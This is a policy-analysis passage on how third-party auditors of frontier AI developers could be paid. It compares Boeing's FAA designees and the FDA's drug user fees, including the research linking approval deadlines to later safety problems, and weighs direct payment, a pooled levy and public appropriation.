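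### Private auditors and Boeing's designees

In all of these audit schemes, the company under review selects and pays the reviewers, and a government short of experts has to supervise them. The same is true of ODA, the system under which Boeing's employees certified parts of the 737 MAX.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would still be considerably more independent than Boeing's designees. They would work for a separate firm, so the developer could not promote or dismiss them individually. They would send their findings straight to the government, whereas Boeing's designees reported to the FAA through the company's managers. A verifier would also have to report within seven days if new information undermined its earlier conclusions. A similar rule might have alerted the right officials to the redesign of MCAS, the MAX's flight-control software.

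Access to information would still be a problem. The bill gives a verifier material "upon request", so the verifier has to know what to ask for. The FAA had people who could have asked Boeing about MCAS and did not. Competition between private firms adds another danger, because a developer that disliked its verifier's report could look for a different verifier. Boeing could not take its aircraft to a more accommodating American regulator than the FAA.

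### Drug review fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a useful comparison because drug companies have paid much of the cost of its reviews for more than 30 years. They cannot sell a new medicine in the United States without its approval. In the 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to make a decision, and companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, complained about the delay. The agency needed more reviewers, but Congress did not want to pay for all of them.

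The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for applications and use the money to hire staff. In return, the agency accepted deadlines, aiming to decide on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months (later ten) and 90 percent of urgent ones within six. It could meet a deadline by approving an application, turning it down or asking for more evidence. By the early 2020s, companies paid more than $3 million for a full application, and their fees covered about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs.

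Fees have given drug review some protection from politics. During the government shutdown of 2018–19, the FDA kept working on applications that companies had already paid for, while the FAA stopped reviewing new aircraft designs. But the FDA could not accept new applications that required a fee, so the protection would have weakened as the shutdown went on. When the health department announced in 2025 that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, it said it would spare drug reviewers. Fees may have been one reason, though officials also had a political motive to avoid delaying medicines.

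Companies gained influence in return. The fee law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its next set of performance goals with the industry before Congress renews it. An individual company cannot cut the agency's income over a decision it dislikes, but the industry as a whole can ask for faster reviews when it agrees to keep paying. Congress also made the fees conditional on a minimum level of public funding, so that legislators could not use them to replace taxpayers' money.

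### Approvals just before a deadline

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who wrote about agencies' reputations, worked with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn to study the effect of the deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), they examined when drugs with new active ingredients were approved from 1950 to 2005. After the deadlines were introduced, approvals clustered in the weeks just before them. Among drugs approved since January 1993, the researchers then compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others.

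The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). They had 4.4 times the odds of receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind (1.2 to 20.5), and 3.3 times the odds of the manufacturer discontinuing at least one form or dose (1.5 to 7.5).

These intervals are very wide because withdrawals are rare. If 2 in 100 of the other drugs were eventually withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 in 100 of the drugs approved just before a deadline were too, but the interval would run from fewer than 3 to about 36. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence of a difference but doesn't measure its size well.

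FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal and said they could not reproduce the result. Carpenter's team corrected some errors but maintained that the pattern remained. Difficult drugs also take longer to review and may be more dangerous anyway, which could explain some of the difference. Drugs that missed the deadline probably included some of the most difficult, yet they were in the safer comparison group. This only partly rules out that explanation, because the group also contained the quick and easy approvals.

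Later research mostly supports the finding. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems and suggested that deadlines cut short final deliberations. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1).

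*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) reports similar surges in approvals at the ends of months, before holidays and in December, and more harmful side effects among the drugs approved then. The industry did not set those dates, so rushed reviews seem to do harm regardless of who causes the rush. This also suggests that the deadline is more of a problem than the fee. None of these studies shows that reviewers approved drugs to please the companies that paid for their jobs.

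Slow reviews also harm people. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to medicines under the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs took at most 56,000. If that is roughly right, the law did much more good than harm, even if some reviewers rushed. The calculation may not apply to AI, since a faster release does not usually save a patient's life and one bad release could affect many people at once.

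The FRONTIER Act puts verifiers on a tight schedule, but a developer would have less reason to hurry them because their unfinished work would not delay a release. The pre-deployment evaluations that OpenAI requested could create a situation much more like a drug review deadline, with the tester still working as a set launch date approaches.

### Three ways of paying

Under direct payment, the developer hires and pays the auditor. This is quick, costs taxpayers little and lets the auditor's budget grow with the work. But the auditor risks losing a client by writing a harsh report. Illinois prevents the crudest abuse by forbidding payments that depend on the result. A dissatisfied developer can still pay in full and choose another firm the next year.

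Suppose an auditor expects to earn $5 million a year from a developer for another four years, or $20 million in total. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, its expected cost to the auditor is $6 million. If a lenient report carries a 2 percent chance that the government will discover the problem and revoke a licence worth $100 million to the auditor, its expected cost is only $2 million, so the lenient report is cheaper. If officials check often enough to raise that chance to 10 percent, the expected cost of leniency rises to $10 million and the harsh report becomes cheaper.

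A licence is therefore much less useful if nobody checks the auditors' work, and Anthropic's draft did not include a licence. The US centre would be a natural choice to do the checking. It could repeat a sample of the verifiers' tests and compare the results, which would take fewer people than testing every model itself. The FRONTIER Act would already let the under secretary order such repeat assessments, although under the bill a private verifier would carry them out.

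A pooled levy removes much of the pressure that individual clients can put on auditors. Every large developer pays a share into a common fund, and a public body uses the money to hire and assign the auditors. Five developers paying $20 million each could raise $100 million a year. For a company just large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, the $20 million share would be about 0.6 percent of its average yearly spending on AI. An auditor who criticised one developer would still get paid and could not lose the assignment at that developer's request.

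Developers could still jointly pressure the fund, as drug companies do when the fee law comes up for renewal. They might ask for a maximum time per audit or a limit on the number of tests. Setting the levy by law for a long period, with no promises about audit speed, would help, though companies would then have less reason to support the levy. The fund would also have only a handful of contributors, so it would lose a large share of its budget if one went bankrupt or left.

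Illinois has adopted a levy, but it covers only the state's administrative costs. Each large developer pays a share of what the emergency management agency spends on administering the law, which should make the agency's work on AI less vulnerable to budget cuts. The levy does not make auditors more independent of developers, because each developer still chooses and pays its own auditor.

Appropriation, in which legislators fund audits from general taxation, protects an auditor from developers' financial influence better than either alternative, but it leaves the auditor dependent on politicians, who may lose interest or dislike the results. Public funding did not stop White House officials from halting the US centre's reports, and a levy would not have stopped them either. However audits are funded, the auditor also needs a legal right to publish, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details.
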